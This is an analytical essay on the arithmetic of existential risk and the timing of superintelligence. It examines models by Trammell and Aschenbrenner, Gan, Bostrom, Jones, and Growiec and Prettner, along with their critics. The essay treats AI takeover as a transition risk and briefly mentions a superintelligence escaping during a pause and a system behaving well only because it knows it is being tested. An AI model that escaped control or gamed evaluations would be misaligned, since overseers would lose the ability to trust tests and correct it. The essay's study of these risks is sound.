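The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened so far. If the rate stays at *δ* a year, the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−*δt*), where e is about 2.718. If the rate varies, adding up each year's hazard gives the cumulative hazard, *X*, and the chance of survival is e^(−*X*).

If the risk of extinction stays at 0.1% a year, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving a century, a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years and a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving ten thousand. The 0.1% figure is an assumption from the economist Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate change.

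Danger of this sort is a state risk, which accumulates for as long as a civilisation stays at a given level of technology. A transition risk arises only once, when a civilisation introduces a new technology. The distinction goes back to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In the online discussion of Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an early version of his argument, a commenter compared the problem to crossing a field in the rain. When rain is falling, running keeps people drier because they spend less time outside. If the drops hung motionless, people would hit the same number at any speed and could stay dry only by not crossing.

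A one-off risk of 10% leaves the same 90% chance of survival as about 105 years of risk at 0.1% a year. The table compares accepting a technology that carries this one-off risk with refusing it.

| Years from now | Refuse it, with the hazard at 0.1% a year | Accept it, and the hazard falls to zero | Accept it, and the hazard halves | Accept it, and the hazard stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
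| 50 | 95% | 90% | 88% | 86% |
| 100 | 90% | 90% | 86% | 81% |
| 200 | 82% | 90% | 81% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 90% | 55% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 90% | 0.6% | 0.004% |

Refusing the technology is safer for about a century even if accepting it would remove every other hazard. If accepting it would only halve the other hazards, refusing is safer for 211 years, and catastrophe is almost certain eventually either way. If it would leave them unchanged, accepting it is never safer. A superintelligence under human control might remove most of these hazards, for example by detecting new diseases early, but it would also have to prevent people from using it to make new weapons.

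### Why faster progress could be safer

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the growth rate with the lowest cumulative risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Economists studying the trade-off between growth and catastrophe used to assume that stagnation was perfectly safe, but this paper does not.

They set out the mathematics in a version from December 2024. In the simplest model there, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard depend only on the level of technology, *A*. The cumulative hazard is then

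*X* = ∫ *δ*(*A*) ÷ *Ȧ* d*A*

where *Ȧ* is the speed of progress, so 1/*Ȧ* is the time people spend at each level. If people move through the same levels twice as fast, they spend half as long at each and accumulate half the hazard.

Suppose a civilisation spends 50 years at a hazard of 0.1% a year and then 50 years at 0.3%, after which the hazard falls to zero. Its cumulative hazard is 0.05 + 0.15, or 0.2, which gives it an 82% chance of survival. If it developed twice as fast, its chance would be 90%. People living through the faster version would see the annual hazard triple 25 years sooner, and might wrongly conclude that speed was reducing their chance of survival. If the civilisation stopped developing at the first level, its cumulative hazard would reach 0.2 after 200 years and keep rising.

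Any constant hazard, however small, makes catastrophe certain if people stay exposed to it for ever. Going back to a safer past would not help for long. The world of 1924 may have been less hazardous than today's, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that people who returned to it would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

Faster progress improves the odds of lasting survival only if the yearly risk of catastrophe eventually falls towards zero. If it never does, a catastrophe will happen eventually, and the speed of progress affects only when. Stopping could then be better for everyone who lives before it happens. At a constant risk of 0.1% a year, a civilisation lasts 1,000 years on average, and at 1% it lasts 100. In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down.

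A dangerous period might also end at an unpredictable time, as in the model in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). If each year brings a 2% chance that the period ends and otherwise a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, people have about a 95% chance of getting through. If the yearly chance that it ends is also 0.1%, their chance of getting through is only about 50%. A halt would do the most harm if it removed the way out of a danger people already faced, and the most good if it began before the danger did.

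### Whether richer societies would buy more safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's second channel is meant to provide the first reason so far to expect the hazard to fall. As people grow richer, they have more to lose from a catastrophe and get less from each extra purchase, so they become willing to give up more consumption for safety.

In the model, people could consume everything their technology allows, *A*, but they choose to consume only a fraction of it, *x*. The hazard is proportional to *A*^*α* × *x*^*β*. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set *α* to 1 and *β* to 2 in their simulation. With those values, if technology doubles *A* and people still consume the same fraction of it, the hazard doubles. If they consume no more than before and spend the whole gain on safety, the hazard halves. They could also consume 41% more than before and keep the hazard unchanged.

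Poor societies in this model consume everything, so the hazard rises with technology. Richer ones eventually spend enough on safety to bring it down. The hazard therefore follows an upside-down U, known as a Kuznets curve, which some economists also see in pollution. This holds even if the planner who makes these choices does not care much about the distant future. The prospect of faster growth also makes the planner more careful before it arrives, because there is a better future to protect.

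The curve falls fast enough to allow lasting survival only if the value of extra consumption drops quickly as people get richer. *γ* (gamma) measures how quickly it drops. When *γ* is 1, a 1% rise in consumption is worth as much to a rich person as to a poor one. At 1.5, the value used in the simulation, the same 1% rise is worth half as much to someone four times as rich. If *γ* is 1 or less, even the best policy ends in catastrophe.

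The simulation begins in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. In the model, the hazard is now about 0.1% a year and rises for roughly another 25 years before it falls, and humanity has about a 65% chance of lasting survival from today. A sudden ten-year leap in progress raises that chance by only 0.7 percentage points. A one-off risk of just over 1% from making the leap would cancel the gain, so the model gives little support for taking large risks with AI to save a decade.

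In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad thinks that even if the risk is high now, it probably won't fall to a low level after a few dangerous centuries. If it stays at 20% a century, the expected future is worth only four centuries like this one, so people who think the danger is great can't count on a long future unless they can explain why the danger will pass. It would also have to pass quickly, because at that level humanity would have a 64% chance of surviving two centuries but only an 11% chance of surviving ten.

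Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for the idea, according to *Summary*, an online digest of his work. But he objected that Aschenbrenner's early model tied the hazard to consumption, although new technology probably causes the worst risks. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their newer model withstands this criticism, and in it the hazard does rise with technology. The newer model still assumes, optimistically, that *β* is greater than *α*, which means that people can always make themselves safer by spending all the gains from new technology on protection. If a new weapon were so cheap and destructive that no amount of spending could offset it, growth would not bring safety.

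The researcher Carl Shulman also objected that the early model has a single decision-maker for the whole world. In the discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, he argued that even rich states may fund dangerous technology because they fear conquest. Trammell and Aschenbrenner now accept that bad policy could weaken or reverse their result, but say the failure would have to be severe and lasting. The AI race could be such a failure, because each competitor bears only part of the harm it might cause and growth gives it more money to race with.

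One of their own examples shows that faster technological growth can be deadly if laws and safety research don't speed up with it. Suppose that safety measures improve on a fixed timetable, and that the hazard is the level of technology divided by the square of the time elapsed. If technology grows with the square root of time, the cumulative hazard stays finite and humanity may survive. If technology grows with time to the power of 1.5, the cumulative hazard grows without limit and catastrophe is certain.

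### When speed adds to the danger

Transition risk does not necessarily depend on speed. If each dangerous experiment carries the same risk whenever people perform it, doing the experiments sooner does not change the total risk. But doing two experiments at once may be more dangerous than doing them one after the other, because nobody has time to learn from the first. In that case, according to a passage from the December 2025 version quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), growth can be too fast for safety, but the safest rate is still above zero if people face any state risk.

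Suppose people must get through a dangerous period that lasts 100 years at today's pace, with a constant state risk of 0.1% a year. At *v* times today's pace, the state risk contributes 0.1/*v* to the cumulative hazard. Suppose also that the transition risk contributes 0.025*v*, so it doubles when the pace doubles.

| Pace compared with today's | Hazard from state risk | Hazard from transition risk | Chance of getting through |
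|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 1.0 | 0.0025 | 37% |
| Half | 0.2 | 0.0125 | 81% |
| The same | 0.1 | 0.025 | 88% |
| Double | 0.05 | 0.05 | 90% |
| Four times | 0.025 | 0.1 | 88% |
| Eight times | 0.0125 | 0.2 | 81% |

Here the safest pace is double today's. If the transition risk were 16 times as great, the safest pace would be half of today's, and if there were no state risk, stopping would be safest. So the safest pace may be faster or slower than today's, and someone who accepts the whole model could still want AI companies to slow down. 2PM, a business commentary, overlooks this when it claims that slower progress is safer only under "extremely narrow conditions".

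### Whether the hazard would stay the same after a halt

The forum user riceissa asked what Aschenbrenner's early model implied if growth stopped for 1,000 years. The model kept the hazard constant, but riceissa expected it to drop because nobody would invent new dangers. The philosopher Toby Ord had put the risk of a man-made existential catastrophe over the next century at about 19%. riceissa estimated that this risk would fall to between 0.3% and 4% without AI and unforeseen technologies, and with less danger from engineered diseases.

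A defender of the model replied that this was the wrong comparison, because most of Ord's risk came from things people had not yet developed. If the current hazard was 1% a century, most of it probably came from existing sources such as nuclear weapons and the climate, so stopping research might cut it only to 0.8%. This is a fair point about the present hazard, but it also supports a halt. If most of the century's risk comes from future technologies, a halt would avoid most of it for as long as it lasted.

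The level of the remaining hazard makes an enormous difference to how long people could safely wait.

| Background risk per century | Chance of surviving 1,000 years | Years of exposure equal to a one-off 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 47 |
| 9.5% (0.1% a year) | 37% | 105 |
| 4% | 66% | 260 |
| 0.8% | 92% | 1,300 |
| 0.3% | 97% | 3,500 |

The hazard might also fall during a halt. Countries could dismantle weapons, sign treaties and build better hospitals with the technology they already had. If the hazard began at 0.1% a year and fell by 1% of its value every year, the cumulative hazard would never exceed 0.1, and humanity would have a 90% chance of surviving for ever. Stagnation is therefore certain to end in catastrophe only if there is a minimum hazard that people cannot remove without new technology. There may well be one, since people can't unlearn how to make a nuclear bomb.

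The risk could also rise if development stops, because dangerous knowledge can still spread to more people and a society that isn't growing may be more inclined to fight over what it has. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* warns that freezing technology does not stop society from changing, but adds that stopping may still be safer in a particular case, since both choices carry risks.

### Safety work during a halt

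Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main results apply to speeding up or slowing down every technology together. They accept that supporting vaccines while discouraging research that helps people engineer diseases may reduce risk more than changing the overall pace, and they say their argument is not a case against regulating dangerous technology. A halt limited to AI would be similarly selective, so their model is not an argument against it. But the halt could also delay protective inventions if scientists needed more capable AI to make them.

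The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wants the United States and China to pause so that safety research can catch up. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor in July 2026. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, uses the group's estimates to model such a pause. In the model, running existing AI systems creates state risk, and training stronger ones creates transition risk. A pause stops only the transition risk, while safety research reduces both.

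In Gan's scenario, AI goes from automating software engineering to outdoing top experts at virtually everything in 18 months, with a 75% chance that people permanently lose control. A 12-month pause at the start lowers that chance to 40%. The extra year adds only 0.018 to the cumulative hazard, while safety research during the pause removes 64% of the later hazard. However, Gan set the productivity of this research so that the result would be 40%, which was the AI Futures Project's guess about the effect of strict safety rules. Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes.

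The scenario is still useful because it shows how the pause would turn out if the guess were wrong. If the research were half as productive and the risk without a pause were still 75%, the pause would leave a risk of about 57%. If the research achieved nothing, the risk would be about 76%, so the year's pause would add only about one percentage point. The increase is this small only if the pause comes early. By the end of the 18 months, the systems are so dangerous that running them for another month carries a risk of more than 40%. People who paused development that late would also have to switch the systems off, if they still could. Gan also leaves out what a rival might do during the pause, beyond setting a limit on the delay.

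### A technology that could take control

If wealth makes a civilisation safer, it takes decades to do so. riceissa asked why Aschenbrenner's graphs covered hundreds of years when people expected the danger from AI within 20 to 100 years. Another commenter, who otherwise defended the model, agreed that if AI arrived that soon, the long-term benefits of growth might never come.

Those benefits also require people to stay in charge. In the model, a planner can always decide to consume less and spend more on safety. If machines took control, people could no longer make that choice, however rich they had become. Gradual disempowerment could weaken this protection too, because output might grow while people lost their say over its use.

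Trammell and Aschenbrenner count only extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare, as an existential catastrophe. People who lived well under machines they could not remove would count as survivors, even though they had lost their dominance. Bostrom's permanent stagnation would not count as a catastrophe either if people lived well. So the growth rate that maximises humanity's chance of survival may not maximise its chance of remaining the dominant species.

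People deciding about AI can still use the survival arithmetic if they treat a takeover as a one-off transition risk. A 5% risk, one of the median answers in the survey of AI researchers, equals the risk that builds up over 51 years at a background hazard of 0.1% a year. For the AI Futures Project's 75%, the equivalent period is nearly 1,400 years. If the background risk is only 0.8% a century, the periods are about 640 and 17,000 years.

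## What waiting would cost people alive today

Humanity might survive a centuries-long halt in AI development, but people alive today would not, unless medicine learned to stop ageing without more capable AI. About 170,000 people die every day. If a superintelligence could cure ageing, those who died during a pause would miss treatments that might have let them live far longer. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to work out how much risk people should accept to get such treatments sooner. He compares humanity to a heart patient who must choose between a risky operation and a fatal disease. He prefers this to the comparison with Russian roulette that critics of AI often make, since someone who refuses to play Russian roulette is safe.

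Whether waiting is worthwhile depends heavily on whose interests count. Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which in his paper means counting only people who already exist. An impersonal view also counts everyone who might be born later, as Bostrom did when he classed a comfortable plateau as a catastrophe. On the person-affecting view, extinction is terrible because it would kill about 8 billion people, but the loss of all later generations doesn't make it any worse.

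### Forty years or 1,400

Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% of people would die each year, and the average person would live another 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, average remaining life is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 when *x* is below about 97%.

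The threshold is much lower if success brings less. If people would live another 60 years instead of 1,400, launching raises life expectancy only if *x* is below one third. The general condition is

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) ÷ (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence and *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch. In the first example, they are 1/40 and 1/1,400. The quality of a year of life is *q*₀ before the launch and *q*₁ afterwards. If the launch made life twice as good, the threshold in the 60-year case would rise from 33% to 67%.

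These figures treat a year of life a thousand years from now as equal to next year. Many people care less about the distant future, and Bostrom's middle case reduces the value of later years by 3% a year. At that rate, 1,400 expected years are worth only about 33, and 40 are worth 18. People may also value extra years less when they already expect many. As Bostrom says, few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them on the spot. His formulas give these limits:

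| Assumptions | Highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching |
|---|---|
| Success brings 60 years, and all years count equally | 33% |
| Success brings 1,400 years, and all years count equally | 97% |
| 1,400 years, with later years discounted by 3% a year | 44% |
| The same, and life becomes twice as good | 72% |
| The same, and extra years matter less to people who have many | 61% |

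The limits are still high, but the 97% applies only to someone with no preference for the near future and no aversion to risking their life.

### Choosing a date

People could also launch later, once researchers had made the system safer. In Bostrom's timing model, the risk of disaster falls by a fixed fraction each year while people go on dying. If the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting a year lowers it by 2 percentage points. But each person has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year and would miss a launch that had an 80% chance of going well. That loss is also 2 points (2.5% of 80%), so there is little to gain from waiting longer.

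The best length of time to wait is

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *p*₀ is the risk at the start and *r* is the rate at which it falls, about 0.105 when it drops by a tenth each year. If the result is negative, people do best to launch at once.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile | Best wait if the risk starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
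|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

An early launch makes sense if safety progress is either very slow or very fast. Many people would die waiting for a small improvement if progress is very slow, and if it is very fast, researchers remove most of the danger within a year or two, so there is little reason to wait longer. The longest waits make sense when the initial risk is high and progress is slow but still worth waiting for.

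Discounting the future at 3% a year usually makes people wait longer, because they care more about surviving the next few decades than about reaching the distant ones. With a 50% risk that falls by a tenth each year, it lengthens the wait from 9.4 years to 11.3. If life after the launch would be twice as good, the wait shrinks to 6.7 years. A large enough improvement in life reverses the effect of discounting, since impatient people want the better life sooner. But people have to survive the launch to enjoy that life, so at these rates they should still wait whenever the risk is above 34%, even if life afterward would be infinitely good.

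The model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which gives people 40 more years on average, but the current rate is 170,000 deaths a day, or about 0.75% of the world's population a year. Most people are young enough to survive a ten-year wait. If the death rate stayed at 0.75% and the risk fell by a tenth each year, people would do best to wait until the risk was 6%, not 19%. Starting from 50%, that would take 20 years instead of 9.4. The best waiting time is somewhere between the two, because people now alive will die at higher rates as they age.

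### A short pause near the end

Bostrom expects a burst of progress in safety research once a system is ready to use, because researchers can then study it directly and use it in their work, followed by diminishing returns. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, then 25% for a year, 5% for five years and 2% after that. The best pause is 1.3 years if the risk starts at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80% or more.

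These lengths follow from the timetable Bostrom assumed, in which the second stage ends after 1.3 years and the third after 6.3. Nobody knows whether safety research would follow that timetable. If the risk that everyone would die started at 50%, it would still be 26% at launch after a 1.3-year pause.

If the most productive safety work can only be done on the finished system, that is a reason to build it sooner. In another scenario, the system would normally take 20 years to build, and the risk starts at 20%. If people could build it immediately, their best choice would be to do so and launch it 1.3 years later. Bostrom sums up this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It requires developers to pause just before launch, when the system is most valuable and rivals may be close behind. They also have to keep control of a finished superintelligence while they study it, and the model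 leaves out the chance that it escapes during the pause.

The best length for a pause also depends on what tests reveal. Bostrom models tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk, so they can expose a very dangerous system but barely help distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. In one scenario, acting on the results lengthens the average pause from 3.9 years to 5.1 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it shortens the pause by two years and slightly raises the risk. The results would be much less useful if a system behaved well only because it knew researchers were testing it.

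A pause could also come too early, and people who thought it had been pointless might refuse to pause again when it would do more good. Or it might never end. Bostrom warns that if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may prefer to wait a few more decades. He finds it safer for the leading company to use its lead for extra precautions, because such a pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he puts current leads at only a few months.

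Bostrom writes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he leaves the impersonal view for future work. In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he asks readers not to fixate on the numbers and says that judging which date is best overall would require considering other important factors.

### Who would gain

An early launch suits some people much better than others. Suppose that success would give everyone 20 more years. Someone with 10 years left would gain on average at any risk below 67%, but for someone with 60 years left the limit is 25%. People who are ill or poor also have less to lose. Bostrom therefore argues that society should launch sooner if it gives extra weight to the worst off. He thinks the opposite view, that a person who has reached about 70 has already had a full life, confuses old age with the illness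 and loneliness that often come with it.

His averages assume that everyone receives the treatments. If only a tenth of humanity received them and lived another 1,400 years, while everyone else still had 40, average remaining life after a successful launch would be 176 years. Launching would then raise the average at any risk below 77%, but nine people in ten would risk death without any chance of living longer. Governments might eventually pay for everyone's treatment, as many did with vaccines, but people who had lost their economic and political influence would have little power to insist on it.

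A superintelligence that spares humanity might still not give people long or happy lives. Its owners might use it to oppress everyone else, and if it could keep people alive for centuries, it could also keep them in misery that long. Bostrom's main models have only two outcomes, death for everyone or a long life at least as good as today's, so they leave out anything worse than death. Even people treated well would live 1,400 years only if they avoided wars and other catastrophes. If a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction remained, their life expectancy would be about 580 years.

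Better medicine could make waiting for superintelligence less harmful to people alive today. Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, since most people now alive could then expect to live that long. A halt that exempted medical AI would not rule out such treatments. But much of the case for hurrying depends on how likely they are without superintelligence, which Bostrom does not estimate.

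### Future generations

Bostrom took the impersonal view in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) and reached a very different conclusion. He argued that every second's delay in settling space wastes the chance for an enormous number of lives, but that even a long delay wastes only a small part of the total, whereas extinction wastes all of it. He calculated that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. The two papers are consistent, because Bostrom already accepted in the earlier one that speed matters much more to someone who counts only existing people.

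Even a modest concern for future people justifies a much longer wait. If the risk again starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, people who care only about their own life expectancy would launch after 9.4 years, when the risk is 19%. If they were willing to give up a tenth of that life expectancy for future generations, they could wait almost 20 years, and the risk would fall to about 6%.

Philosophers disagree about whether such concern is a duty. *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* (2024) argues that all person-affecting views, which permit but do not require people to create happy people, have implausible consequences. In the classic case, a couple can either conceive now and have a child with a painful illness, or wait a few months and have a different, healthy child. Most people think the couple should wait, but if the ill child's life would still be worth living,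 having that child harms nobody. Impersonal views also have difficulties, since they can imply that people ought to have as many happy children as possible, even at great personal sacrifice.

Bostrom notes that *x* can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. His simplest model therefore gives the same result for a 97% chance that everyone dies and a plan that is certain to kill 97% of people. Nearly everyone would reject that plan, even if it let the rest live for 1,400 years. Yet it would leave about 250 million survivors who could have children and carry on human culture, while the gamble would probably leave nobody. So showing that a gamble raises life expectancy is not enough to make it acceptable.

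### What people want besides long lives

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that people don't care only about their own well-being. He expects that an ordinary person would find it absurd to be asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000. Bostrom does consider people's concern for their families, but he thinks its effects roughly cancel out, since grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake and young people may want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. Häggström replies that this covers only people already alive, and he also cares about those not yet born.

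It is hard to tell how much most people share this concern. Governments spend far more on current citizens than on people who will live centuries from now, and many people choose to have few or no children. But someone can want humanity to continue without wanting children or saving money for distant descendants. The Future of Life Institute's poll on superintelligence also suggests that many Americans would reject the risks in Bostrom's tables.

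Häggström is particularly angry that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds a superintelligence. He also accuses Bostrom of making a reckless case that he can later disown as a mere calculation. This is partly unfair, because Bostrom states the paper's limited scope in its subtitle and conclusion. Häggström's most striking example, an immediate launch at a 95% risk, also holds only if safety research achieves nothing and people don't discount the future at all. But the surgery comparison does raise the question of consent, because a surgeon needs the patient's permission however good the odds, whereas a few companies would be making this decision for everyone.

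### How much risk greater wealth would justify

Bostrom's large numbers come from longer lives. Economists have asked how much risk people should take to become richer, and their answers depend heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year of use. He values a year of an American's life at about $250,000, roughly six times the average American's annual consumption. As people use the AI and get richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them. They should stop using it when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, because the 1% risk of extinction then cancels out the 10% gain.

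How long that takes depends on *γ*, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. If *γ* is 1, people should use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a 33% chance of extinction. If *γ* is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, with a 4% chance of extinction. If the AI instead carries a 2% risk each year, they should never start, because 2% of six years' consumption is more than the 10% they would gain. If *γ* is 2, even infinite wealth would make life only a sixth better than it is for an average American today, so it could not justify a one-off extinction risk of more than one in seven.

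In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) compare an economy that people run, growing at 1.75% a year, with one that AI has taken over. They argue that truly explosive growth would require such a takeover, because human decisions would be too slow. The table shows the largest risk of immediate extinction they find worth taking for growth of 30% a year, with the future discounted by 3% a year.

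| Value of *γ* | Total risk accepted in Jones's model, at 1% a year | One-off risk accepted by Growiec and Prettner | The same, if people now consume 20 times the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 45% | 72% |
| 1.5 | 8% | 0.28% | 14% |
| 2 | 4% | 0.001% | 2.7% |

The tiny figures in the third column depend on how well off people already are. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times the level at which life has no value in their model. When *γ* is well above 1, people that rich would gain almost no well-being from consuming more. The last column uses the same formula with a more believable starting point, and the acceptable risks are much larger. But they still drop steeply as *γ* rises, and most of the estimates of *γ* that Growiec and Prettner cite are above 1.

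Jones's main exception is AI that reduces death rates, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. Someone who expects AI mainly to make people richer should therefore accept only a small risk of extinction, while someone who expects it to cure ageing might reasonably accept much more. Neither calculation assigns any value to humans staying in charge. Bostrom would count 1,400 happy years under machine rule as a complete success, and Growiec and Prettner's best outcome is a benevolent AI that has permanently taken over.

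Poorer people gain more from each extra dollar, so Jones expects them to be more willing to gamble on AI than the rich. But Growiec and Prettner think that a few political leaders and heads of AI companies will probably decide whether to take that gamble, and that these people's careers suggest an unusually high tolerance for existential risk.
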